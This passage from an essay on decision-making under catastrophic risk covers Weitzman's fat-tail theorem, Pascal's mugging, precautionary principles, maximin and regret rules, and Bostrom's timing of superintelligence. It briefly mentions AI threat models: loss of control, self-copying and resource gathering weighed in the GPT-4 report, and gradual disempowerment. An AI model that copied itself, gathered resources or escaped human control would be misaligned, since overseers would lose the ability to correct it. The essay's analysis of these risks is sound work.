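1. Extra consumption is worth more to poorer people. On a common assumption, halving people's consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much to them.
2. Suppose economists know the variance of future economic growth, meaning how widely it might range around its average. They can then describe it with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Terrible outcomes become rare so quickly along this curve that they add little to the total.
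3. In reality, economists have to estimate the variance from limited evidence, so they must give some weight to the possibility that it is very large. Averaging over all the possible variances turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has a fat tail.
4. To value the extra unit, economists multiply its worth in each possible future by the probability of that future and add up the results. Along the fat tail, the worth eventually rises faster than the probability falls, so the sum grows without limit.

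An invented example shows the difference between thin and fat tails. Each probability is relative to the chance that consumption halves once. In the thin-tailed case, the probabilities fall as they would along a bell curve, while in the fat-tailed case, an outcome with twice as many halvings is 64 times less likely.

| Number of times consumption halves | Worth of an extra unit | Worth × probability, thin tail | Worth × probability, fat tail |
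|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.00008 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 65,536 | Almost 0 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 4.3 billion | Almost 0 | 256 |

With the fat tail, the later rows outweigh all the earlier ones combined. An analyst who stopped after four halvings would miss this and conclude that both tails were harmless.

Sixteen halvings would leave people with less than a 65,000th of what they consume today, and nobody could live on that. Weitzman therefore sets a floor on consumption at the level where people die, and derives it from how much they would pay to survive. If survival is worth 100 times a year's consumption, the floor is about 1% of present consumption, falling to about 0.1% if survival is worth 1,000 times. The sum is now finite, but the theorem shows that it grows without limit as the value of survival rises, and nobody knows that value even roughly for civilisation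 as a whole.

Weitzman expected critics to object that infinity is unrealistic and that they could cut off the tail. He answered that a cut-off replaces infinity with a very large number that depends on where the analyst made the cut. More evidence reduces the tail's influence by narrowing the range of plausible variances. But however much evidence there is, a high enough value of survival makes the tail dominate again.

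Weitzman calls the result a "generalized precautionary principle" for dangers with potentially unlimited losses. He exempts dangers whose damage people have strong reasons to think is limited. A cyberattack on payments would be exempt if its losses stopped well short of everything people own. The theorem thus gives a mathematical reason to treat dangers differently depending on whether their losses are limited. It does not justify treating extinction as an infinite loss, because eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, which is finite.

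#### Nordhaus's objection

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that a fat tail is not enough. The tail must be very fat, and people must also be extremely averse to poverty. Nordhaus describes the tail with a number k, which is smaller for fatter tails, and the aversion to poverty with a number α. In his simplified version, the sum is finite if:

k + 1 > α

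Nordhaus estimated k from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and most of his estimates were between 2.3 and 4.5. If k is 3, α would have to be at least 4 for the sum to grow without limit, which he considers higher than people's observed aversion to risk. Weitzman's examples use an α of 2.

This is good evidence about wars and depressions but not about extinction. Every country in the data had an outside world to trade with or ask for help, and none lost its whole population.

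Nordhaus also points out an absurd consequence of treating zero consumption as infinitely bad. People would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Societies do not behave this way, and it is hard to argue that they should.

His last objection, the most useful for policy, is that Weitzman's theorem describes how bad the future might be but includes no decision that could change it. The possibility of an asteroid too large for anyone to deflect might dominate the expected loss, but it should not influence what people do, because d in the break-even rule would be zero.

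We can still check whether the rarest events determine the result of a calculation. Nordhaus imagines planners deciding how far from a fault line people may build. They choose 100 metres based on the worst earthquake expected in a century, then repeat the exercise for the worst in 1,000 years, 10,000 years and so on. If the recommended distance levels off, they can safely ignore anything rarer. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the rarest events determine the decision and there is no best distance.

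Nordhaus concludes that nobody has yet found a real case of the second kind, but he lists asteroids and "robotic enslavement" among the possibilities that deserve attention. In a later article, Weitzman (2011) said he was much more committed to his basic ideas than to the technical details. The two largely agree on the basic idea that an analyst should find out whether the worst cases change the answer before leaving them out. That is a reason to study extinction risks carefully, but it does not justify unlimited sacrifices to avoid them.

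### Whether a mere possibility is enough

If only people now alive count, the break-even rule gives very small probabilities little weight. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would save 0.008 lives in expectation, worth $80,000 at $10 million per life. The rule gives such probabilities far more weight if future lives count equally and there might be 10^52 of them, Bostrom's estimate for a future that includes minds running on computers. Lowering the risk by one in 10^40 would then save a trillion lives in expectation, more than a hundred times the number of people now alive.

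Bostrom illustrated the problem in a short dialogue, *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), which develops an idea from Yudkowsky. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a much larger sum. Pascal thinks he is almost certainly lying. The mugger keeps raising the promised reward until even a minute chance that he is honest makes handing over the wallet the better bet, so Pascal gives it to him.

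Pascal could escape the mugger's argument if larger promises made the mugger sufficiently less believable. For instance, if promising ten times as much made him ten times less believable, the expected reward would never increase. Larger promises deserve more distrust, but nobody has shown why distrust should always grow that fast.

The mugger exploits fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of an enormous gain or loss can outweigh any certain ordinary one. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues for this view, which most people find ridiculous, mainly by showing how strange the alternatives are. If a slightly lower chance of a sufficiently larger reward is always an improvement, then a series of improvements can lead from a certain reward to an almost impossible one. Anyone who denies that the final gamble is better than the certain reward must reject one of the steps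 or deny that a series of improvements makes things better overall.

Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism may have to let irrelevant facts affect their choices. Which charity they should donate to could depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt. Most people would find that almost as hard to accept as Pascal's decision.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas illustrate the difficulty in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024). A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, which seems a good trade. He keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is about 2 in 10^22, so the person is almost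 certain to die.

Beckstead and Thomas identify three responses, each with a serious drawback. A person who accepts every trade gives up a guaranteed year for a ticket that will almost certainly yield nothing. A person who stops somewhere must refuse an improvement, however large, because of a tiny extra risk. A person who says that every trade is an improvement but that the final ticket is worse than the original must reject the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

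Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), recommends ignoring sufficiently small probabilities. He thinks people can reasonably choose different thresholds, and suggests one in two quadrillion for himself. Such a threshold lets someone refuse Pascal's mugger once his promises are improbable enough. Monton's own threshold has little effect on the debate about AI, because even very sceptical forecasters give probabilities of extinction far above it. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, which would rule out many more precautions.

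Ignoring small probabilities is a problem when they add up. The chance of a fatal crash on one car journey is well below Buffon's threshold, so his rule implies that wearing a seat belt is pointless on every trip, even though seat belts protect against a substantial risk over a lifetime of driving. One researcher might lower a 1% risk of extinction by one in a billion, while 100,000 researchers together might lower it by 1 in 10,000. If each of them ignored their own contribution, nobody would do the work. A sensible threshold therefore has to apply to the combined effect of many actions, but deciding which people and which actions to group together is partly arbitrary.

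It is possible that superintelligence will destroy humanity, and also possible that only a superintelligence could save humanity from some other danger. If the mere possibility of a disaster were enough to justify action, it would justify both banning superintelligence and building it as quickly as possible. Even someone who lets a tiny probability of extinction outweigh everything else therefore needs some evidence about which possibility is more likely.

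Gathering that evidence is hard when nobody can list everything that might go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and that insurance specialists then estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. The government once asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues hope this process would reveal overlooked dangers and also show that some fears are exaggerated, since a vague danger may seem much less likely once someone has to spell out every step. The resulting probabilities would still be judgements, but they would be more informative than knowing only that a catastrophe could happen.

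### Whether the risk from AI is tiny

Many people who worry about AI reject the comparison with Pascal's mugger because they think the probability of extinction is much too high for it to apply. The philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) makes this case in a short online essay, *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. He argues that humanity will probably build a superintelligence eventually and that reasonable people should allow at least a 1% chance that this happens within five years. He adds that nobody can be confident humanity would survive for long afterwards, and that people might lose control gradually even without a sudden leap in AI's abilities. He thinks a 1% chance of developing such a technology within a decade is enough to call for urgent research and precautions.

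The 1% in this argument is the chance of building a superintelligence, so the chance of extinction could be considerably lower. If a superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction would be 0.1%. That is still eight million expected deaths among people now alive, and taking that risk seriously doesn't require a theory of tiny probabilities. Chappell's essay leaves open which precautions people should take, so it does not by itself support a worldwide ban.

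Readers raised several objections in the comments. One argued that most decades will not produce a superintelligence, so the starting probability for any given decade should be far below 1%. The reader thought current AI systems are not a step towards superintelligence because they lack essential abilities, such as working out what they need to learn and then learning it efficiently. The reader also quoted Ada Lovelace's 1843 warning against exaggerated ideas of what a computer could do, written about a century before anyone built a general-purpose electronic computer.

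Chappell replied that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade when AI has surprised almost everyone and some experts think superintelligence may be close. He thought no one could credibly deny that the present is among the 100 greatest periods of progress in computing before superintelligence. He added that even Lovelace's contemporaries could have given rapid progress a small chance while being 99% sure that they would soon hit an obstacle.

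The list helps show that 1% does not require much confidence, but it assumes that superintelligence will arrive and that about 100 such periods will be enough. A sceptic could reject both assumptions. However, AI has improved greatly since this exchange in January 2026, which makes it harder to be more than 99% sure that current methods won't lead to superintelligence.

Another reader objected that nobody can test such a claim, and Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar objection to forecasts of rare events. This is a reason to distrust precise figures and, equally, any confident claim that the risk is negligible.

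One commenter put the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million, which implies 800 expected deaths. If each life is valued at $10 million, removing the risk entirely would be worth about $8 billion. Someone who accepts this figure can support some research but should oppose spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Their disagreement with Chappell is about the evidence on AI, and philosophical arguments about fanaticism can't resolve it.

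The sceptical reader who quoted Lovelace also said that AI safety already gets plenty of attention, and that researchers can't make a technology safe before it exists. The first objection matters because early spending usually achieves more than later spending, so another billion dollars may achieve little in a well-funded field. The second is a more direct challenge to Chappell, since it would apply even if the probability were 10%. A large risk justifies a costly precaution only if the precaution would lower the risk. If nobody yet knows how to lower it, the best use of money may be to find out which safeguards work, and the break-even rule then applies to the chance that this research succeeds.

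## Rules for acting when the probability is unknown

The break-even rule requires an estimate of how much a precaution would lower the probability of a catastrophe. If the evidence doesn't support such an estimate, people can still list the possible outcomes and compare them. The rules for this comparison differ mainly in how much weight they give the worst outcome.

### Weak and strong precaution

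The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action before anyone has proved a danger. The best-known weak version, in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. If the same rule covered disease, a government could refuse to stockpile masks because they cost too much, but not because nobody had proved that an engineered pandemic was coming.

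Under strong versions of the precautionary principle, uncertainty is itself a reason to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of the Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up at a 1998 conference in Wisconsin. Under that statement, people should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof.

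In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) calls the weak versions of the precautionary principle sensible, and few people would disagree. But a weak version does not justify extreme caution about superintelligence. It would stop a developer from skipping a cheap safety test just because nobody had proved its system dangerous. A strong version would stop the developer from releasing the system until it had shown the system was safe, which nobody yet knows how to do for a superintelligence.

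### One choice under three rules

In a hypothetical example, a company can switch on a powerful AI system now or wait ten years while researchers learn how to make it safe. If the system is already safe, switching it on now would cure diseases that will otherwise kill 20 million people in those ten years, but if it is dangerous, it would kill everyone. Waiting would eliminate the danger, but the 20 million people would die.

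| Choice | Deaths if the system is dangerous | Deaths if the system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 8 billion | 0 |
| Delay | 20 million | 20 million |

If p is the probability that the system is dangerous, the expected loss is 8 billion × p lives from proceeding and 20 million lives from delay. Delay is better whenever p is above 0.25%. Someone who knows only that p is between 1% and 10% can therefore choose delay without a precise figure, since the expected loss from proceeding is 80 million to 800 million lives. But if p could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%, the expected loss from proceeding is between 800,000 and 800 million lives, and the calculation doesn't show which choice is better.

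Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, needs no probabilities. Proceeding could kill eight billion people and delay could kill only 20 million, so anyone who follows maximin delays.

Minimax regret also works without probabilities. The rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between a choice's outcome and the best outcome available in the same circumstances. If the system is dangerous, proceeding has a regret of 7.98 billion deaths, because delay would have prevented that many. If the system is safe, delay has a regret of 20 million deaths. The rule therefore again favors delay.

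The three rules part when the possible catastrophe is smaller:

| Deaths if people proceed and the system is dangerous | Expected loss | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Delay if p is above 0.25% | Delay | Delay |
| 30 million | Delay if p is above 67% | Delay | Proceed |
| 10 million | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed |

In this example, maximin leads to the same choice as assuming the system is certainly dangerous, and minimax regret to the same choice as assuming a 50% chance that it is. People who follow these rules avoid stating a probability, but they act as if they had chosen a high one.

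If the system could kill only ten million people, more people would die with delay than without it, whether or not the system was dangerous. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) recommend discarding any option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. They argue that no rule for choosing among the remaining options is best in all circumstances, so philosophers and economists disagree about which rule best represents precaution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Sven Ove Hansson favours maximin because precaution means avoiding the worst outcome, while Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke favour minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

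The example also assumes that waiting removes the danger. If waiting only reduced the chance of extinction from 10% to 1%, both options would have the same worst outcome, eight billion deaths. Maximin, a rule known for extreme caution, would then give no reason to wait, even though waiting would save about 700 million lives in expectation.

### When maximin is reasonable

The philosopher John Rawls used maximin in a theory of justice but thought it suited only special conditions. Stephen Gardiner turned those conditions into a precautionary principle. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) quotes Gardiner's opening example, in which one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds would have good reason to choose the second.

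Gardiner thinks people should follow maximin when four conditions hold:

- They have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

Rawls supplied the first three requirements, and Gardiner added realism. Whether a danger meets them depends partly on which precaution people are considering.

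| Condition | Engineered disease | Cyberattack | Loss of control of a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reliable probabilities | Met, although natural epidemics have left a record | Met for attacks that kill millions, but not for ordinary ones | Met |
| Little to gain by taking the risk | Met for mirror bacteria, but not for all research on viruses | Met for keeping manual controls, but not for giving up computer networks | Disputed |
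| Unacceptable outcome | Met | Met for a national blackout lasting months | Met |
| Realistic threat | Met for a pandemic, but doubtful for extinction | Doubtful for millions of deaths | Disputed |

Mirror bacteria fit the conditions for maximin best, because people would lose little by not making them. Superintelligence fits less well. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst AI scenarios would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, so it is hard to argue that people would care little about what they gave up. But a one-year delay gives up far less than a permanent ban, so someone might accept maximin as an argument for the delay but not for the ban.

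Economists often object that maximin makes sense only for people who are infinitely averse to risk. Sunstein thinks this objection fails when people have no probabilities at all, because it assumes that they know the odds and ignore them. But he also thinks such complete ignorance is rare. Officials can often say, for example, that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1% and 5%. Any probability in that range would justify delay in the example with eight billion deaths, so maximin wouldn't be needed to justify it.

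Past applications of the conditions are also a reason for modesty. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops met them, but Sunstein says this example now looks badly out of date. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, argues that no single rule could capture good precaution and offers several practices from navigation instead.

### Whether extinction is the worst outcome

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* gives two ways to justify giving the worst case extra weight. People who cannot assign precise probabilities may decide as if the odds were unfavourable. People may also be risk-averse, giving worse outcomes more weight even if they know the odds.

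The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that risk avoidance can lead to the unwelcome conclusion that preventing extinction is a mistake. If humanity survives, the future might be wonderful, but it might also contain misery on an enormous scale. For someone who counts future lives, that misery would be worse than extinction. If this person also gives the worst outcomes enough extra weight, the risk of misery can outweigh the chance of a wonderful future.

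Risk avoidance can make survival rank below extinction even when the future will probably be good. Suppose a good future is worth 100, a miserable one −100 and extinction 0, and the chance that the future is good is 70%. The ordinary expected value of survival is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40, much better than extinction. One standard way to model risk avoidance starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. Survival is then worth −100 + 200 × 0.7² = −2, slightly worse than extinction.

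Few people would accept this conclusion, so the calculation gives more reason to doubt one of its assumptions than to favour extinction. Someone could reject such strong risk avoidance, count only people now alive, or hold that letting humanity die out is wrong whatever the future might contain. But risk avoidance supports caution only when combined with a judgement about which outcome is worst, and people who care most about the far future may find that judgement hardest to make.

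### When every option carries a danger

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all", because action and inaction both carry risks. For example, the principle forbids research on a dangerous virus because it might cause a laboratory accident, but it also forbids stopping the research because that might leave people without a vaccine in the next epidemic.

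Sunstein thinks people overlook the contradiction because they notice only some of the dangers. Most people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. They also think of vivid threats more easily than dull ones and tend to see nature as benign. Someone who worries that an AI system could kill people may therefore forget the patients it could have cured.

The philosopher Daniel Steel answers the objection that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis by requiring precautions to be proportionate. A precaution must be consistent, meaning that the version of the principle that justifies it must not also forbid it. It must also be efficient, meaning that it has the smallest costs and side effects of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

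To apply Steel's test, people must specify how severe a harm has to be, and how strong the evidence for it, before the principle applies. If the threshold is a scientifically plausible threat of extinction, a ban on making mirror bacteria seems to pass, since nobody has described an equally plausible way for the ban itself to cause extinction. A ban on superintelligence is harder to judge. If it would probably lead a less careful group to build the same system in secret, it might create the kind of danger it was meant to prevent. People have to compare such possibilities before the test can settle a case, but it does keep them from considering only one side.

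Sunstein later accepted a narrower rule, arguing in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst cases when catastrophic outcomes are possible. One reason is that people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Another is that politicians may delay without good reason when they would have to pay for precautions now and the benefits would come much later. The rule also reflects the difference between known and unknown odds.

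Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends paying to keep options open when a harm would be irreversible. A government unsure whether it will ever need to stop a dangerous AI system could pay now for reliable ways to shut down large data centres, without shutting any down. This would cost less than a ban and let the government act on later evidence, provided the evidence arrives while people can still shut the data centres down.

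Even a rule limited to catastrophes can require too much. Sunstein imagines a society facing ten, twenty or a thousand potential catastrophes of unknown probability. Spending heavily to eliminate each one might leave nothing for very bad events with a 90% chance of happening. He therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people would lose by avoiding it. He considers strong protective measures reasonable, including against AI, if the danger is genuinely catastrophic and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts that people may end up taking too many such measures.

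### Which imagined catastrophes count

The philosopher Neil Manson objects that people can pair any action, including any precaution, with an imagined catastrophe, so they can't decide what to do based on the mere possibility of disaster. He compares acting on such possibilities with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The wager has the same problem because, for all anyone knows, God might instead punish people who believe things to avoid punishment.

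In the earlier example, adding one invented possibility, with no evidence for it, can reverse a rule's advice. Suppose that only the new AI system could stop some other disaster, so that delay would kill 8 billion people and proceeding would kill nobody. With this possibility added to the table, both options have the same worst outcome, so maximin cannot choose between them. The maximum regret is now 8 billion deaths for delay and 7.98 billion for proceeding, so minimax regret switches from delay to proceeding.

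The usual reply is that a precautionary rule applies only to dangers with a credible mechanism. Hopster reports that scholars of the precautionary principle, despite their other disputes, seem to agree that the threat must be a realistic possibility and not a far-fetched fantasy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Resnik would judge plausibility by scientific standards such as coherence, precedent and explanatory power. A threat can meet these standards and still be very unlikely.

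By this standard, an engineered pandemic is credible because people can already modify viruses and viruses already spread. Loss of control has no full precedent, but critics can examine the causal argument for it step by step, and the attack on Hugging Face supports some of the steps on a small scale. There is no such argument or evidence for an alien fleet that destroys every planet lacking a superintelligence. The test does not always favour caution, because a secret project by a less careful government also has a credible mechanism and so belongs in the table.

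Sunstein finds this reply puzzling, because anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic must know something about its probability. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, suggest replacing the sharp line between scenarios that count and scenarios that don't with a weight from 0 to 1 for each scenario, its "degree of membership" among the possibilities. The decision-maker then multiplies the regrets in each scenario by its weight.

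If the invented rescue story gets a weight of 0.01 and the other scenarios get 1, the largest weighted regret from delay falls from 8 billion to 80 million. The largest weighted regret from proceeding is still 7.98 billion, so minimax regret favours delay again. Dominitz and Manski found that this kind of weighting often fails for maximin. If all outcomes have positive values, multiplying the least credible scenario's outcomes by a weight near zero makes that scenario look like the worst one.

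Unlike probabilities, these weights need not add up to 1, so people can change one weight without changing the rest. But choosing them requires judgement. Someone who gave the rescue story a weight of 1 would get the opposite advice, and the method provides no way to prove them wrong.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the 1940s, physicists building the first atomic bombs on the Manhattan Project worried about a danger with a credible mechanism, that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to start a chain reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) reports that most of them thought this very unlikely, but the stakes were so high that three were assigned to study it. In their report, the three supported the majority view but ended by calling further work "highly desirable".

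The project exploded its first bomb in the Trinity test in July 1945, and the atmosphere did not ignite. Physicists now know that it could not have ignited.

Accounts differ on how much the physicists knew before the test. Häggström presents the final report as coming before the test but dates it to 1946, a year after the test took place, so it can't have justified going ahead. Jason Matheny, then director of the Georgetown University research centre CSET, said that physicists didn't show why ignition was impossible until after the test, and that by one account Enrico Fermi had put the probability as high as 10%. But Hans Bethe's reassuring calculations in 1942 had given the physicists some grounds for confidence.

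Even a careful calculation can leave something out. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because a form of lithium they had assumed to be inert contributed to the explosion. A calculated probability of one in a billion is therefore unreliable if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation omits something important.

Häggström sees a parallel with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. The company's technical report concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own. The report added that further research was needed, but OpenAI released the model anyway. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system, which amounts to a strong precautionary principle.

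The parallel with the Trinity test is good evidence that capable people will go ahead before they have settled whether everyone would survive. It is weaker evidence of how large the risk is. The physicists could calculate how fast burning air would lose heat, but nobody has equations that predict what a superintelligence would want. Trinity also showed that later bombs of the same kind would not ignite the atmosphere, while the safe release of one AI system is only weak evidence that a more capable one would be safe.

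Häggström also compares an AI developer to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. The decision about AI is harder than this comparison suggests, because advanced AI might bring benefits far greater than five minutes saved. Häggström points out that the possible loss is also far greater, and that the driver, unlike AI developers, asks the people who would bear the risk.

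### Repeated exposure to ruin

A passenger who survived one such jump might accept another, and then another. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that this is how small risks lead to ruin, meaning a loss from which nobody can recover. If each exposure has a probability q of causing ruin, and the exposures are independent, the chance of ruin after n of them is:

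1 − (1 − q)^n

| Exposures to a 1-in-10,000 risk | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99% |

Häggström applies the same reasoning to AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that an extinction risk below 2% would not justify halting AI development. If companies accepted a 2% risk with each new model, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after 35 releases.

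This arithmetic is a strong objection to judging each release as if it were the only one. However, ruin becomes certain only if the risk per release does not fall fast enough. If the risk were 2% for the first release and halved with each later one, the total would never reach 4%. The risks might also share a cause. If the risk from every release depended on whether current training methods produce deadly aims, and the chance of that were 2%, a hundred releases could carry a total risk of only 2%.

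Taleb and colleagues go further and treat ruin as infinitely bad, so no benefit can justify any chance of it. This is a form of fanaticism, and it also leaves people unable to choose. Humanity faces some chance of ruin whatever it does, if only from asteroids, so every option would have infinite expected harm. To choose between them, people would still have to compare the probabilities of ruin.

Taleb and colleagues restrict their rule to harm that is irreversible and can spread through a whole system. They exclude small-scale nuclear power, for example, because an accident would do only local damage. By that test, a cyberattack whose damage engineers can repair calls for ordinary risk management, while a self-spreading mirror bacterium or an uncontrolled superintelligence calls for precaution.

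### Judging one release or the whole series

In a reply to the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises a related problem. A precautionary principle, under which people should avoid policies with a sufficient chance of very serious harm, does not specify whether people should apply it to a single decision or to a whole series. This gap complicates what might seem to be a precautionary case for banning powerful AI.

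For instance, the principle might apply whenever the chance of extinction exceeds 1%. If each new system adds 0.05%, every release stays far below the threshold, and its benefits may make it seem the obvious choice. Thirty releases together carry a risk of about 1.5%, so the principle would forbid the series. Drawing on work by Johanna Thoma, Vredenburgh adds that the threshold is likely to be vague, so even a developer who knew it was near could argue that one more release would make no difference.

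The two ways of applying the principle give opposite advice, so people can't just adopt what both recommend. Vredenburgh expects culture and politics to determine which one governments use, and the slow response to climate change makes her doubt that they will look far enough ahead to ban powerful AI. This is more a practical difficulty than a defect in precaution, because a government could set a limit on the total risk from all releases. It would still need a way to estimate how much of that limit each release used up.

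Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to persuade people to ban dangerous AI. Vredenburgh agrees but doubts that anyone could rely on this as a strategy. A regulator who kept safety rules weak, hoping that an accident would build support for a ban, would be using the victims as a means to an end. The accident would also have to be severe enough to change public opinion but not so severe that it ended humanity.

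If people lose control of AI gradually, there may be no accident to learn from. Vredenburgh compares this danger to a banking system that holds less and less cash. As long as banks can borrow from each other, individual failures cause little trouble and do not lead to stricter rules, until one more shock brings down the whole system. Central banks now run stress tests to estimate how banks would cope with such shocks. Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop similar tests of how vulnerable societies are to AI, which would not require waiting for a disaster.

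## What caution costs and which risks it adds

People die while they wait for a technology that could have saved them, and opponents of extreme caution begin with those deaths. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, put the number of deaths in 2025 at 63 million and the world's population at about 8.2 billion. Suppose superintelligence could eventually prevent a share s of such deaths. Postponing it by a year then costs s × 63 million lives, while lowering the risk of extinction by d saves d × 8.2 billion lives in expectation. Counting only people now alive, the year breaks even when:

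d = s × 63 million / 8.2 billion ≈ s × 0.77%

| Share of deaths superintelligence could prevent | Lives lost through a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 630,000 | 0.008 percentage points |
| 10% | 6.3 million | 0.08 percentage points |
| 50% | 31.5 million | 0.38 percentage points |
| 100% | 63 million | 0.77 percentage points |

How much a year of waiting can lower the risk depends partly on how large the risk is. Suppose a year of safety research removes a tenth of the risk. If the risk is 10%, waiting lowers it by one percentage point, which justifies the delay even if superintelligence could prevent every death. If the risk is 1%, waiting lowers it by only 0.1 points, and the delay is worthwhile only if superintelligence would prevent less than about 13% of deaths. Someone who thinks the danger is small and the potential medical benefits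 are large therefore has a good reason to oppose even a short delay.

The share should include only deaths that people could not prevent without superintelligence. If less capable AI could discover most of the same drugs, a ban on the most dangerous systems would lead to far fewer deaths. Delay would still lead to deaths if clinical trials were slow, because starting a year later means finishing a year later. With slow trials, though, fewer people now alive would live to benefit.

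Counting deaths also ignores how many years of life each person loses. A new drug might give an 80-year-old ten more years, whereas the average person would lose about 40 to extinction. The cuts needed would then be only a quarter of those in the table. But if superintelligence could restore old people to youth, extinction would also deprive everyone else of centuries of life, and the figures in the table would be about right.

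### Bostrom on speed and safety

Nick Bostrom has analysed the harm from delay twice, with very different results. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) counts all the people who might ever live. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would prevent more than ten trillion lives.

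Bostrom nevertheless concluded that someone who counts all possible lives equally should always put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny fraction of what they offer, whereas extinction would waste all of it. If the stars remained usable for a billion years, a 1% chance of losing everything would be as bad as a delay of ten million years. Bostrom added that the answer is less clear for someone who cares only about existing people, because those people have to survive until the technology arrives.

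Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works through that second case. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence led to treatments that kept everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and p is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years of life whenever:

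(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

By the same arithmetic, it would be worth killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest could live 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that trade, which is a reason to doubt that expected years of life are all that matter. Comparing launching superintelligence soon with never launching it also overstates the case for haste, since most people who want caution would accept a safe superintelligence later.

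#### When to wait and when to launch

Bostrom's fuller model therefore lets people choose a date. Each year of waiting lowers the risk by some fraction, but people keep dying in the meantime. Selected results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show the best waiting time for people now alive:

| How fast safety work lowers the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
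|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% a year | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% a year | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% a year | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% a year | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best when the risk is high and safety work lowers it at a moderate pace. Waiting only adds deaths if safety work achieves nothing, and if safety work lowers the risk very quickly, there is soon little to gain from waiting longer.

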